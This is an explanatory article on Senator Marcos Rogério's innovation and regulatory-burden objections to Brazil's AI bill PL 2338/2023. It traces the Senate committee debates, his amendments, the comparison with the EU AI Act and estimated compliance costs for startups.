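# Marcos Rogério's innovation and regulatory-burden objections to Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

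## The bill and Rogério's part in its passage through the Senate

Bill 2338 of 2023, or PL 2338 (for *projeto de lei*, "bill"), is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people, bans a few uses and attaches duties to others. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, has not yet voted on it.

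Marcos Rogério, who represents the Amazonian state of Rondônia, was one of the senators who sought changes to the bill. He belongs to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, which is also abbreviated PL. He and his allies are associated with the objections that the bill was too precautionary, followed the EU AI Act (a 2024 regulation) too closely, and would burden Brazilian startups and deter investors.

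### Where the bill came from

In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to write a single text that could replace several AI bills before Congress. One of these, PL 21 of 2020, had passed the Chamber in 2021 and consisted mostly of principles, with few enforceable duties. The jurists delivered a much more detailed draft in December 2022, and Pacheco filed it under his own name as PL 2338 in May 2023.

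That August a temporary Senate committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, took up the bill. Carlos Viana, a senator for Minas Gerais, chaired it. The rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report and accepts or rejects amendments, was Eduardo Gomes of Tocantins. Gomes and Rogério, who bargained over the bill, belonged to the same party.

Under Brazilian procedure, a rapporteur can offer a *substitutivo*, a full replacement for a bill's text. Gomes read his report on one to the committee on 18 June 2024. He revised it on 4 July, 28 November and 3 December, and made the last corrections aloud on 5 December, the day the committee voted. By then senators had filed 198 amendments and withdrawn four, according to the official transcript of that meeting, Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024). The final report also disposed of seven competing bills, including PL 21.

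### How it works

The text the Senate passed bans developing or using AI to manipulate people into harming themselves or others, to exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, or to predict from someone's personality or past behaviour that they will commit a crime. Public authorities may not run social scoring. The bill also bans autonomous weapons and, with exceptions for policing and justice, live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places. In the last round of changes, Gomes added an express ban on systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material.

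High-risk systems rank below the banned uses and remain legal but carry extra duties. They include software that selects students or job applicants, decides who gets essential public services, helps with medical diagnosis, assists judges or drives a vehicle on public roads. Regulators can add to the list.

A company's duties under the bill depend on its role. A developer builds the system, a distributor supplies it, and a deployer (*aplicador*), such as a bank or hospital, uses it. For high-risk systems, the duties include keeping documentation, testing for reliability and discriminatory bias, and arranging human oversight. The bill also provides for an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents a system's effects on rights and the steps taken to reduce harm. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, contest a decision and seek human review. The bill has separate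 rules for general-purpose and generative models that pose systemic risk, and for the use of copyrighted works in AI.

A network called the SIA, the national system of AI regulation and governance, would enforce the law. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate it, while existing regulators would keep charge of their own sectors. Gomes explained that, under the final text, the ANPD would act directly only where an economic activity has no sector regulator. He rejected an amendment to give business confederations seats in the SIA because, he said, the system exists to coordinate public bodies and has no representative function. The SIA would also have to study periodically whether the law needs updating, a requirement that Gomes counted as partial acceptance of one of Rogério's amendments.

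Penalties start with a warning. Fines are capped at R$50 million per infraction, and a private company's fine also cannot exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes. Regulators can also publicise an infraction, suspend a system, or bar a company for up to five years from the regulatory sandbox, the bill's scheme for testing new products under supervision.

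### Rogério in the committee

Rogério was an alternate member of the CTIA and also led the opposition in the Senate during 2024. His first significant intervention came on 18 June 2024, just before Gomes read the report. Viana, somewhat irritated, opened that meeting by saying that he and Gomes had been trying to present the report for at least three weeks, but kept running into discussions that senators could have held long before. The committee's mandate would expire in August, and he wanted a vote before the July recess. He said the committee would be doing the country a disservice if requests kept arriving simply to delay the matter.

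Rogério acknowledged that he had filed several such requests himself. But he spent most of his speech praising Gomes, whom he liked as a rapporteur because he had not "fallen in love" with his own report. He argued that no one could put a brake on the technology, but that the country needed safeguards, guarantees and security. He had already submitted a series of amendments and promised Gomes he would study the subject in depth and bring more, as the transcript in Senado Federal's *16ª* (2024) shows. Viana replied that people who had taken part in the committee's public hearings had already produced 40 amendments, and that he saw no reason for another 40 or 50 on a subject the Senate had been discussing for a year. Rogério answered that each senator was free to present his own.

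This exchange was part of a dispute over whether the Senate had consulted enough, in which senators gave conflicting counts of the public hearings. On 18 June, Viana said there had been nine. At the same meeting Fabiano Contarato, a Workers' Party senator who wanted to move ahead, counted ten, with more than 80 guests. On 9 July Viana gave a total of 12, including five that the committee had added at the request of Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister from Rogério's party. Nine plus five is 14, so at least one of Viana's figures must be inaccurate. On 5 December Senator Chico Rodrigues credited Gomes with "more than 80" hearings, but he seems to have confused the number of hearings with the number of guests.

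Pontes, who had presided over most of the early hearings, made the better argument for more time, which was that the witnesses had spoken about Pacheco's original bill. "Now we have another text," he said, and the committee should hear people on that one. Laércio Oliveira, a senator who had filed nearly 30 amendments, agreed and wanted the hearings held before the report was read. Contarato thought the committee had debated the subject exhaustively and would never find a text that satisfied everyone. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader, argued for speed because another, much weaker bill might otherwise prevail. Pontes had a fair point in June, since a rapporteur's substitute can differ a good deal from the bill it replaces. His argument was weaker once the committee had held the five extra hearings, and by July the complaint had changed. When Viana insisted that every sector had been heard,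 Izalci Lucas, another Liberal Party senator, replied that they had been heard but not satisfied.

On 9 July, Rogério made his most openly procedural move, a point of order against the review that, as he understood it, Viana had granted on 4 July. Senate rules allow members one period of up to five days to review a report before they vote. Rogério argued that the grant was void because a committee can decide only with a majority of its members present, granting a review is part of deciding, and the attendance list on 4 July had shown only six names. If he had won, the five days, which on his reading ended that day, would have had to start again.

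Viana rejected the point, saying that on 4 July he had granted only extra time, not a review, because the committee had already had its review at an earlier meeting. He said this was the 18th meeting, but the committee's December agenda dates the review to 18 June, when the 16th meeting took place. Rogério said Viana's answer amounted to accepting his request "in reverse" and asked the committee to note that its minutes mentioned no review. The dispute made little practical difference, because Viana then announced that he would not put the report to a vote that day. He had agreed this with Gomes that morning and wanted to clear up the disputed points one by one first.

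Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), the transcript of the July meeting, records what Rogério told the committee after the vote was postponed. He said he had gone through the text article by article and found that AI was its smaller part, a "cerne menor". In his view, much of it concerned online networks in general and disinformation. The argument about startups came that morning from Izalci, who wanted to wait until after the recess. Rogério thanked Viana, the chair, for the delay and said he had "great interest" in seeing the bill advance, at the right time and with the right text. But the two men strongly disagreed about what the bill covered. Viana had said in June that the report stayed well away from fake news, and in July he accused critics outside the Senate of crying censorship to make money on social media. He called this a circus ring, and Rogério objected to the word.

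The vote was delayed by five months. Gomes presented a further revision on Tuesday 3 December, but the bill was not on that day's agenda, and Senator Rodrigo Cunha later said the senators had needed the two extra days. When the committee met on 5 December, Rogério was among the members who praised the result. "Regulating is a necessity," he said, so long as the law did not create mechanisms that stopped the technology from advancing. He thought the new text achieved balance "em boa medida" (in good measure), if not completely.

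Gomes listed seven of Rogério's amendments as accepted, one in full and six in part. They concerned assessment duties, the scope of the law and freedom of expression, and one contributed to the removal of internet platforms' systems from the high-risk list. Viana said Rogério had made a very important contribution to the discussions behind the final report. Most of this bargaining took place outside the public meetings. Rogério approved of that, saying the sharper arguments had taken place in a setting where senators could work constructively without bringing ideology into a technical debate.

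Rogério left a disagreement over copyright open. He accepted that AI companies were violating the rights of authors and other professionals and that Congress should act, but he objected to doing so in the AI bill. Brazil already has a special law on copyright, and he argued that if a second special law covered the same matter, courts would have to decide whether the newer rule or the more specific one prevailed. He thought this uncertainty would weaken the protection artists were asking for. He proposed amending the copyright law instead, through an urgent bill that could pass alongside the AI law, and offered to work for it. Out of respect for Gomes's position, he did not insist on his own amendment in the committee.

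The committee approved the report by symbolic vote, in which the chair asks those who agree to stay as they are and no names are recorded. Rogério's speech is therefore better evidence of his position than the vote. It fits what he had said in June and July, when he also wanted a law, though a different and later one. The requests and the point of order gave Viana some reason to suspect stalling, but a senator who meant to kill the bill would hardly have defended the compromise in December. Gomes also changed the text in Rogério's direction during the months of delay.

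Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, supported the report but announced that his side would reopen two of Rogério's successful amendments on the Senate floor. Rogério expected this and called it natural. The committee approved two requests for urgent treatment, and on 10 December the full Senate passed the bill and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### The bill in the Chamber

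Two years later the bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, hoped for a vote in the special committee on the bill by 9 June 2026 and in the full house by the end of that month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) argues that the delay left companies in a regulatory vacuum.

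Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached. After the election, the bill was not among Motta's stated aims for the rest of the year, which were a new voting system and campaign rules for social media, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta quer votar sistema distrital misto e regras para redes sociais* of 28 October. As of early December 2026, there is no report of a Chamber vote on the AI bill.

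If the deputies amend the text, it must return to the Senate, and Rogério may well have left by then. On 4 October he won the governorship of Rondônia in the first round, beating Adailton Furia (Larrubia, 2026, *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia*) with 57.02% of the valid vote (Sória, 2026, *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia no 1º turno*). He is still a senator, but Brazil's new governors take office on 6 January 2027 (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026, *Cresce a expectativa sobre a futura equipe do governador Marcos Rogério*), and he will not take part in any Senate vote on the bill after that.

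## The dispute over assessment duties and risk lists

Critics who called PL 2338 too precautionary objected that it requires companies to act before anyone has shown that their systems cause harm, and that it lists in advance the uses it classifies as dangerous. In their view, firms would pay to guard against harms that might never happen, and new technology would soon make the lists out of date.

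On 5 December 2024, Rogério said Brazil should regulate AI "mas sem criar mecanismos que impeçam o seu avanço" (but without creating mechanisms that stop its advance). According to the Senado Federal transcript, he also wanted rules without "the utopia of control", but he did not name a duty or a high-risk use that would stop AI's advance. His amendments are a better guide to what he wanted done about assessments and risk lists.

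### Fear and obsolescence

Marcos Pontes made the fuller argument at the 4 July meeting transcribed in Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He accepted that Brazil needed a law and thought regulating by risk was the best approach. But he wanted senators to examine the banned and high-risk categories closely, because a careless entry could stall a sector the country needed.

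He also warned against legislating out of fear. He said people who do not understand AI imagine that it can do things it cannot, and gave the example of a Terminator walking into the room and shooting. In his view, fear also makes legislators want to put everything into the AI bill. Someone who has suffered from a deepfake, for example, wants the bill to cover deepfakes, although Brazil already has a penal code, a civil code and an internet law.

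Rogério also argued that the law could become obsolete. AI changes by the second and Congress amends laws slowly, he said, so senators should ask whether the bill would still be valid in ten years. Izalci Lucas joked about the same problem in December, saying the law should have a paragraph allowing changes every week.

Pontes added a remark he had heard in the United States, that not using AI is riskier than using it because you can only mitigate a risk you know. Developers do learn about a system's faults from its use, but the remark is a weak argument against impact assessments, which are meant to find out what the risks are. In some fields, developers may also learn very little from use alone. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator, pointed out on 5 December that people could lose a job, or fail to get one, without knowing why, and that someone could set an algorithm to admit only white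 candidates. Nobody will report the harm if the applicants never find out about it.

The complaint about fixed lists applies less well to the bill, because Gomes kept the high-risk list open so that regulators could add uses as they appeared. He argued that a closed list would make the whole model static and unfairly favor companies whose risky uses were missing from it, and he thought this could hurt Brazilian industry.

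An open list leaves companies unsure how regulators will classify their products next year, because a list that is easy to update is also easy to extend. Gomes tried to address this concern by partly accepting an amendment from Mecias de Jesus, a senator for Roraima, that strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons when they add a use. He rejected three other amendments on how the bill sorts systems by risk.

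Senators and the IAB, a national institute of lawyers, also criticized the bill's complexity. In its opinion on the July text, the IAB called the bill a model of "extrema complexidade" (extreme complexity) with deep technical regulation.

### Rogério's amendments

Twelve of the 17 amendments Rogério filed in the committee dealt with the bill's scope, principles, definitions, assessments, risk classes or later review. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, lists all 12 under his name. Its labels are brief, and the subject of amendments 120 to 123 is clear only from the report that Gomes read on 4 July.

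| Amendment | Change sought | Result on 4 July | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | New definitions of an affected person or group and of the impact assessment (art. 4) | Rejected | Rejected |
| 74 | Deletion of definition XXXV (art. 4) | Rejected | Accepted |
| 75 | Trade and industrial secrets among the law's foundations (art. 2) | Accepted | Accepted |
| 76 | Deletion of principle X (art. 3) | Rejected | Accepted in part |
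| 77 | Changes to principles II and VI (art. 3) | Rejected | Rejected |
| 78 | Changes to two of the exemptions from the law (art. 1) | Rejected | Accepted in part |
| 79 | A change to the opening clause on scope (art. 1) | Rejected | Accepted in part |
| 120 | Changes to the impact assessment | Rejected | Accepted in part |
| 121, 122 | Changes to the risk classification | Rejected | Rejected |
| 123 | A change to the preliminary provisions (arts. 1 to 4) | Rejected | Rejected |
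| 158 | A review after three years | Not yet filed | Accepted in part |

Amendment 73 could have mattered a great deal, though it looks technical. Senator Esperidião Amin's reasons for rewriting the same two definitions in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* show why, although Rogério's wording may have differed. Amin objected that the bill's definition of an affected person included people whom a system had helped, left no worse off, or touched only indirectly. He wanted it to cover only those who suffered serious harm as a direct result. He also objected that the impact assessment looked only at negative effects, and proposed weighing them against benefits to innovation and the economy.

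The second proposal is reasonable, since a regulator can hardly judge a medical system without knowing whom it helps. The first would have narrowed the law considerably. The bill gives affected people the right to an explanation, and under Amin's wording a job applicant might have had to show serious harm before asking why the software had rejected their application. Gomes rejected Rogério's amendment, and Amin withdrew his own before the Senate floor vote.

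On 5 December, Gomes listed number 76 among Pontes's amendments, which was almost certainly a slip. The official record credits it to Rogério, as Gomes had in July, and the December list also credited Pontes with number 97, which was Laércio Oliveira's. If number 76 is counted as his, Rogério succeeded at least in part with ten of his 17 amendments. Gomes named seven of these as Rogério's on 5 December. The other three are number 76 and numbers 74 and 75, which Gomes had accepted before that meeting.

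### From July to December

In July Gomes accepted Rogério's amendment 75, on trade secrets, and rejected the other ten then before him. He said the opening articles had to stay broad to protect rights properly. Responding to the amendments on impact assessments, including number 120, he defended public participation, publication and the hiring of outside consultants. He argued that risk-based regulation must come with some public scrutiny and minimum guarantees, though publication would have to respect trade secrets and intellectual property.

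Gomes did not use that argument against amendments 121 and 122, which concerned risk classes, and gave no separate reason for rejecting them. But he did move towards the critics on risk classification. Senado Federal's *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338* proposed that the high-risk test should consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and Gomes added this to article 14. He also revised the risk articles so that they would not place whole sectors in the stricter class, which he called a pro-innovation approach.

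Gomes made his larger concessions after the delay. On 28 November he accepted amendment 74 and part of 78, and by 3 December he had also accepted parts of 76, 79, 120 and 158. He said he partly accepted 120 to remove "excessive" requirements for impact assessments, though five months earlier he had rejected the same amendment in the name of public scrutiny. He did not say in the meeting which requirements he had cut.

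The preliminary assessment, a company's own first check of its risk level, also changed. It had been compulsory, but Gomes told the committee on 5 December that it was now good practice. The change probably dates from the text of 28 November, because Mecias de Jesus filed amendment 171 on 2 December to make it clearer that the assessment was optional. Gomes rejected this and three similar amendments, saying that the assessment rules were already much more flexible, out of respect for economic freedom.

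Rogério proposed Amendment 158, which the official record describes as a three-year review, to keep the law from becoming obsolete. Gomes instead put periodic studies by the SIA into article 78. This is weaker than a fixed review date because Congress may ignore the regulators' advice. It still meets part of Pontes's objection, and regulators can meanwhile extend the high-risk list without a new law.

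The Senate passed the committee's December text without changing its substance. Senators adopted no further amendments on the floor and adjusted only the wording of article 44.

### A ten-person firm under the two texts

Suppose a firm of ten people sells software that screens job applicants. An employer buys it to score CVs and decide whom to interview. Under the bill, the firm is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Choosing among job applicants is a high-risk use under article 14 in both texts, and none of the changes that Gomes announced in July or December removed it from the list. The firm could still use the wording on likelihood and severity to argue against that classification.

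Under article 12, the July text required the firm to make a preliminary assessment of its product's risk level before selling it. The December text made this assessment optional. The change saves this firm little work, because article 14 clearly lists hiring software.

Both texts give rights to people affected by a high-risk system, though Gomes changed the relevant article, Article 6, in December. The employer would normally handle an applicant's request for an explanation or a human review, but would probably need the firm's help to explain a score.

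Under Article 18, on governance, the firm must document and test a high-risk system and record how it operates. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, listed preventing bias among the obligations in the text before the final deal. These duties remained in December. One July change may help small companies, because it lets a firm keep automatic records through its own process instead of a dedicated tool.

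The impact assessment in Articles 25 to 28 is probably the heaviest requirement. In July, the firm faced both the assessment and the rules on public participation, publication and outside consultants that Gomes was then defending. By December, Gomes had trimmed the requirements around the assessment, but the assessment remained. He also told regulators to consider a system's life cycle when writing the detailed rules, to limit their discretion.

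Article 50 limits fines to 2% of revenue, so a firm that earns R$5 million a year in Brazil, excluding taxes, and belongs to no larger group would pay at most R$100,000 per infraction. Suspension would be much worse than a fine for a company with one product.

The December text removes a formality and some of the procedure around the impact assessment for a firm with a high-risk system, but most of the firm's duties remain. The change to article 12 matters more to companies outside the high-risk class, because the July text required even a firm selling a spelling checker to assess its product before release. The charge of excessive precaution was strongest against that requirement. Neither Pontes in July nor Rogério in December estimated what any of these duties would cost.

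Some of the critics' proposals would not have helped such a firm either. Jesus and Oliveira, each in an amendment titled *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed requiring suppliers and developers to do the impact assessment whenever the preliminary assessment rated a system high-risk. That would put the work on the ten-person seller and leave out the employer, which may be far larger and knows how it uses the scores.

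### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the bill answer that it is already proportionate. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, argues that the heaviest duties fall only on those who create the greatest risks to fundamental rights. Gomes had made a similar argument in July, when he limited one of the high-risk criteria to "relevant" harm. He also denied that waiting was the cautious choice. He considered the existing situation the worst regulation there is, with a few people ruling over everyone and nobody under any obligation.

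Part of the reply is that Article 1 exempts research, development and testing before a system reaches the market. Gomes thought this broad enough and rejected an amendment to widen the exceptions. The ten-person firm can therefore build and test its software without the high-risk duties. However, Gomes accepted a clarification that the other legislation named in the clause applies to every activity the clause covers, and the exemption ends once the firm sells the product. The exemption answers the fear that the bill would stop experiments, but it does little about the cost of selling the result.

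Supporters also point to the easier terms for small firms. The bill includes measures to support microenterprises, small companies and startups, and in July Gomes corrected the text so that these would take effect as soon as the law was published. But the measures do not exempt small firms from the bill's duties. Article 14 classifies a system by its purpose and context, so a small developer of hiring software is in the same class as a large one. Regulators have yet to write the rules that will largely determine how much lighter the small developer's duties become.

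Classifying by use makes sense because a biased screening tool built by ten people can turn away as many applicants as one built by ten thousand. Gomes followed the same logic when he rejected three amendments under which a change of purpose alone would not have altered a company's role under the law. He said that a new purpose can by itself change the risk. For example, an employer that buys a general text-sorting program and uses it to screen job applications creates a danger that the seller may never have considered.

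Supporters also object to making the preliminary assessment optional. Coalizão Direitos na Rede describes the assessment as the way for companies to understand which risk class they belong to. If so, making it optional lets a firm avoid the question. Skipping the assessment does not change the firm's legal position, since hiring software is high-risk whether or not its developer has checked. But a company that skips it is less likely to begin the impact assessment, and the regulator will have no early document to request. The danger is small for uses plainly on the list and greater for products near the boundary, where a company can more easily persuade itself that the high-risk rules do not apply.

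## The comparison with the EU AI Act and the effect on startups and investment

Rogério said little about Europe. On 18 June 2024 he told the committee that AI was not a routine subject for any parliament, and that Europe, which had moved early to regulate it, "já teve que fazer reformas" (has already had to make reforms). He was asking for more time (Senado Federal, *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). In those remarks and in his speeches of 9 July and 5 December, he neither claimed that the bill copied European law nor mentioned startups or investment.

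In July Rogério did say that Brazil should follow free, democratic countries and not "the exception in the world", but he was talking about disinformation and named no country. In his written case for amendment 157, on freedom of expression, he relied instead on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its three-part test for restrictions on speech. The economic arguments came from his allies Izalci Lucas and Marcos Pontes, and other senators compared the bill with the EU's law.

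### Europe's reforms

When Rogério spoke, the EU had no AI law in force to reform. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024 and the member states had followed in May, but it did not enter into force until 1 August. He may have been thinking of the draft, which the EU had rewritten heavily since 2021, partly to cover general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Pontes went further at the same meeting, saying Europe had had to withdraw its legislation because it was heavily criticised and did not work for several sectors. The EU never withdrew the Act.

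Later events have supported Rogério's remark more. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and most of those for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

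The proposal, which needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, kept the Act's risk classes. It is therefore stronger evidence that companies need guidance before their duties begin than that sorting systems by risk was a mistake. Companies in Brazil could also face duties before they have guidance, because regulators would write much of the detail after the law passes. According to a summary published by the Câmara dos Deputados, a witness at a Chamber hearing proposed a simplified, compulsory preliminary assessment, with two years to define the method.

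Pontes said Brazil could watch other countries, copy what worked and avoid what had gone wrong. He compared this to driving the winding BR-101 highway at night in fog, when he would let a bus overtake him and follow 50 or 100 metres behind because the bus driver knew the road. This is a sensible argument for waiting, but hardly one against borrowing from Europe. The bill has been in the Chamber since March 2025, which has given Brazil much of the delay he wanted.

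### The copying claim

Senators' comparisons with Europe were milder than the word "copy" suggests. In the amendments on impact assessments described earlier, Oliveira and Jesus said in almost the same words that the bill had similarities with the EU's legislation. They also called the initiative laudable and necessary. A harsher article on the news site RedeGN, written soon after the Senate created the committee in August 2023, described the jurists' text as strongly inspired by the EU's "criticised" proposal.

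Izalci made nearly the opposite complaint to critics who found the bill too European. On 9 July he objected that article 1 regulated the technology itself instead of its uses, and said that Britain, Japan, the United States, Singapore and Europe did things "totally differently". By December he was satisfied on this point, and praised Gomes for making the text compatible with what the rest of the world was doing.

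The EU AI Act and PL 2338/2023 overlap a good deal. The table compares the Act as adopted in 2024 with the bill as the Senate passed it.

| Feature | EU AI Act | PL 2338 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Banned uses, high-risk systems, transparency duties for some others | Banned uses, high-risk systems, lighter duties for others |
| Checks on high-risk systems | Conformity assessment and CE marking before sale; rights impact assessment by some deployers | Testing, documentation and an algorithmic impact assessment; no CE-style marking |
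| Banned uses found in only one law | Emotion recognition at work and in schools; mass scraping of face images | Autonomous weapons; systems for producing child sexual abuse material |
| General-purpose models | Duties for most models, and more for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Separate duties centred on systemic risk; no computing threshold |
| Individual rights | Complaint to an authority; explanation of some decisions | Explanation, contestation and human review |
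| Liability for harm | Left to other laws | Refers to the consumer and civil codes; courts can shift the burden of proof |
| Copyright | A compliance policy and a summary of training data | Payment to rightsholders for works used in commercial systems |
| Regulators | The EU's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems | The ANPD as coordinator; sector regulators in their own fields |

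The bill and the EU AI Act share a basic design. Both ban manipulative systems and some predictions of crime, treat hiring and education as high-risk areas, and apply the idea of systemic risk to powerful models. The resemblance need not be a fault. In a University of Brasília dissertation on Brazilian AI policy from 2017 to 2024, Hungria studies how contact with international rules strengthens the technical basis of the country's legislation. A Brazilian company that sells abroad may also save money if the rules are similar.

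The bill adds too much to the EU AI Act to be called a copy. It pays much more attention to the rights of affected people and builds on Brazil's data protection law, which already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions. It also provides for payment for copyrighted works, which the EU Act does not.

The bill's right to human review and copyright payments add costs that the EU AI Act does not impose. The bill also requires a rights impact assessment for high-risk systems in general, whereas the EU requires one only from certain deployers, mainly public bodies, providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems. The bill's maximum fines are lower, however. The EU's can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned use, while Brazil's stop at R$50 million and at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. Rogério's objection about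 the burden on companies would have been stronger if it had targeted particular duties rather than their European origin.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), two lawyers and a computer scientist, argue most fully that the bill is in no way a copy of the EU Act and that criticisms of the Act cannot simply be applied to it. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, they point out that the bill went through four substitute texts in the Senate. In their view, Europe chose a prescriptive law of more than 200 pages with centralised supervision, while Brazil chose a more flexible one that relies on existing sector regulators. Mendes has a stake in the bill because she was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted the original version.

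The contrast Bioni and his co-authors draw between the EU Act and the Brazilian bill is partly right but overstated. The Act is longer, but the bill is short partly because it leaves details to regulators, whose rules companies would also have to follow. On supervision, Bioni and his co-authors cite Spain, which created a new AI agency. But the Act also lets member states appoint existing authorities, and financial supervisors generally keep oversight of AI that banks use in financial services.

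They also describe the Brazilian approach as *ex post*, meaning that regulators respond to actual uses instead of setting every rule in advance. This description fits the powers the bill leaves to regulators, but not its list of banned uses or the testing and documentation required of developers of high-risk systems.

### Would startups leave?

Izalci warned of the danger to startups on 9 July, saying that the young people who run them could do all their current work over the internet from other countries, according to Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He cited a report from the CNI, the main industrial confederation, on the difficulties the bill would create for innovation. Viana replied that the committee had met nine of the confederation's ten points and that the tenth had now become controversial.

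Pontes had made a similar argument in June. He said Europe tended to restrict commercial uses of AI and the United States to allow them, and asked his colleagues where they thought AI companies would go. He argued that technology companies move easily, and that if they left, Brazil would lose tax revenue and find the departures almost impossible to reverse. Neither senator named a company that had left a country because of an AI law or planned to leave Brazil because of the bill.

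Software firms can move more easily than factories, but moving would not free their Brazilian customers from the bill. If the ten-person developer of hiring software moved to Miami, the employers using it in Brazil would still be deployers of a high-risk system. They would still need documentation and explanations, and would probably demand them from the developer. A firm with mostly foreign customers has more to gain from leaving, although the EU Act covers foreign suppliers that sell in the EU. Brazil is more likely to lose founders who choose another country from the start, and that loss is much harder to measure than a company moving its office.

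Both senators also gave reasons other than strict regulation for Brazil's weakness in technology. Izalci said the country was already far behind, partly because of a lack of investment. Pontes blamed poor funding, priorities and planning for Brazil's lag in semiconductors. He also noted that banks and health companies already follow compliance rules stricter than the bill, which suggests that it would add fairly little to their burden. The regulatory-burden objection is more persuasive for a new firm in a lightly regulated field such as recruitment.

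### What compliance would cost

The numbers in this debate come mostly from Europe. To calculate total costs in its 2021 impact assessment of the draft Act, the European Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It had not counted systems on the market. For a high-risk system worth €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, which together is roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value.

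The supporting study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, also estimated a much larger cost. A company without a quality management system, the procedures it uses to control its products, might spend €193,000 to €330,000 on creating one. A large manufacturer usually has such a system already and can spread the cost over many products, which a startup with one product can't do. An average cost per AI system can therefore make the law look cheaper for small firms than it is.

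appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, set a survey of 113 European startups against the Commission's estimate in its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). A third of the startups thought their systems would be high-risk, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. The two estimates measure different things, since the Commission's is a share of all applications and appliedAI's is a share of the startups that answered. The founders were also classifying themselves under a draft, and saying that one is considering a move costs nothing.

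In 2023 appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in companies and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not clearly classify the other 40%. That uncertainty may be the most useful European finding for Brazil, because a company that cannot tell which class its system is in must pay for legal advice before it knows whether it has any duties. Brazil's open list of high-risk uses could leave many companies in that position. The percentages do not transfer to Brazil, because the two laws have different lists and the two economies use different systems.

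The case made in Brazil has weaker numerical support. Empresas & Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, puts the cost of compliance at €50,000 to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized European company with a high-risk system. Even the lower figure is more than three times the Commission's highest total for one system. The newspaper attributes the range only to "sector surveys", so readers cannot tell whether the range includes setting up a quality management system. It also reports that venture capital for European AI startups fell by about 15% in 2024, partly because of worries about regulation. But the Act's first duties did not apply until 2025, and a single year's fall does not show how much the law contributed.

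The newspaper compares the maximum fine of R$50 million with a typical early funding round for a Brazilian AI startup, which was R$10 million to R$50 million in 2024, and calls the fine a death sentence. It leaves out that fines are also capped at 2% of a company's annual revenue in Brazil, so a single fine could reach R$50 million only if that revenue were at least R$2.5 billion.

The Brazilian Association of Artificial Intelligence and E-commerce (ABIACOM) told Congress in an open letter that the bill created severe barriers for small companies and startups, according to E-Commerce Update's *Artificial Intelligence regulation project should harm SMEs and startups, according to ABIACOM*. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, took a more balanced view in its study of the bill's possible effects on companies. It wanted clear rules that promote innovation without endangering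 safety or fundamental rights, and it warned that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty. If that is right, postponing the bill also harms investors.

### Data centres and copyright

The committee's most direct decision on investment concerned amendment 155, which proposed free zones specialising in data centres for AI. The Senado Federal's official record lists Viana, the committee's chair, as the author. The amendment is easy to attribute to Rogério because the Senate received it on 2 December 2024 together with his amendments 151 to 154.

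Gomes rejected the free zone because it would let companies import equipment without paying tax, which he said could discourage Brazilian manufacturers. Senado Federal records no objection from Rogério when Gomes announced the decision on 5 December. The choice was between two kinds of investment and did not involve the bill's rules on risk. Data centres need expensive processors and would benefit from cheap imports, while Brazilian equipment makers benefit from the taxes that keep imports expensive.

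In September 2025 the federal government created Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. It offered relief from federal taxes on equipment in exchange for commitments such as reserving part of the computing capacity for the Brazilian market. The government used a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. In the Chamber's debate on the AI bill, the Recife technology hub Porto Digital asked for data centres to be spread more widely around the country. In a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, it also asked for regulatory sandboxes to be limited to recognised innovation hubs and to require prior approval. That might improve coordination, but it would shut out startups elsewhere and favour hubs like Porto Digital.

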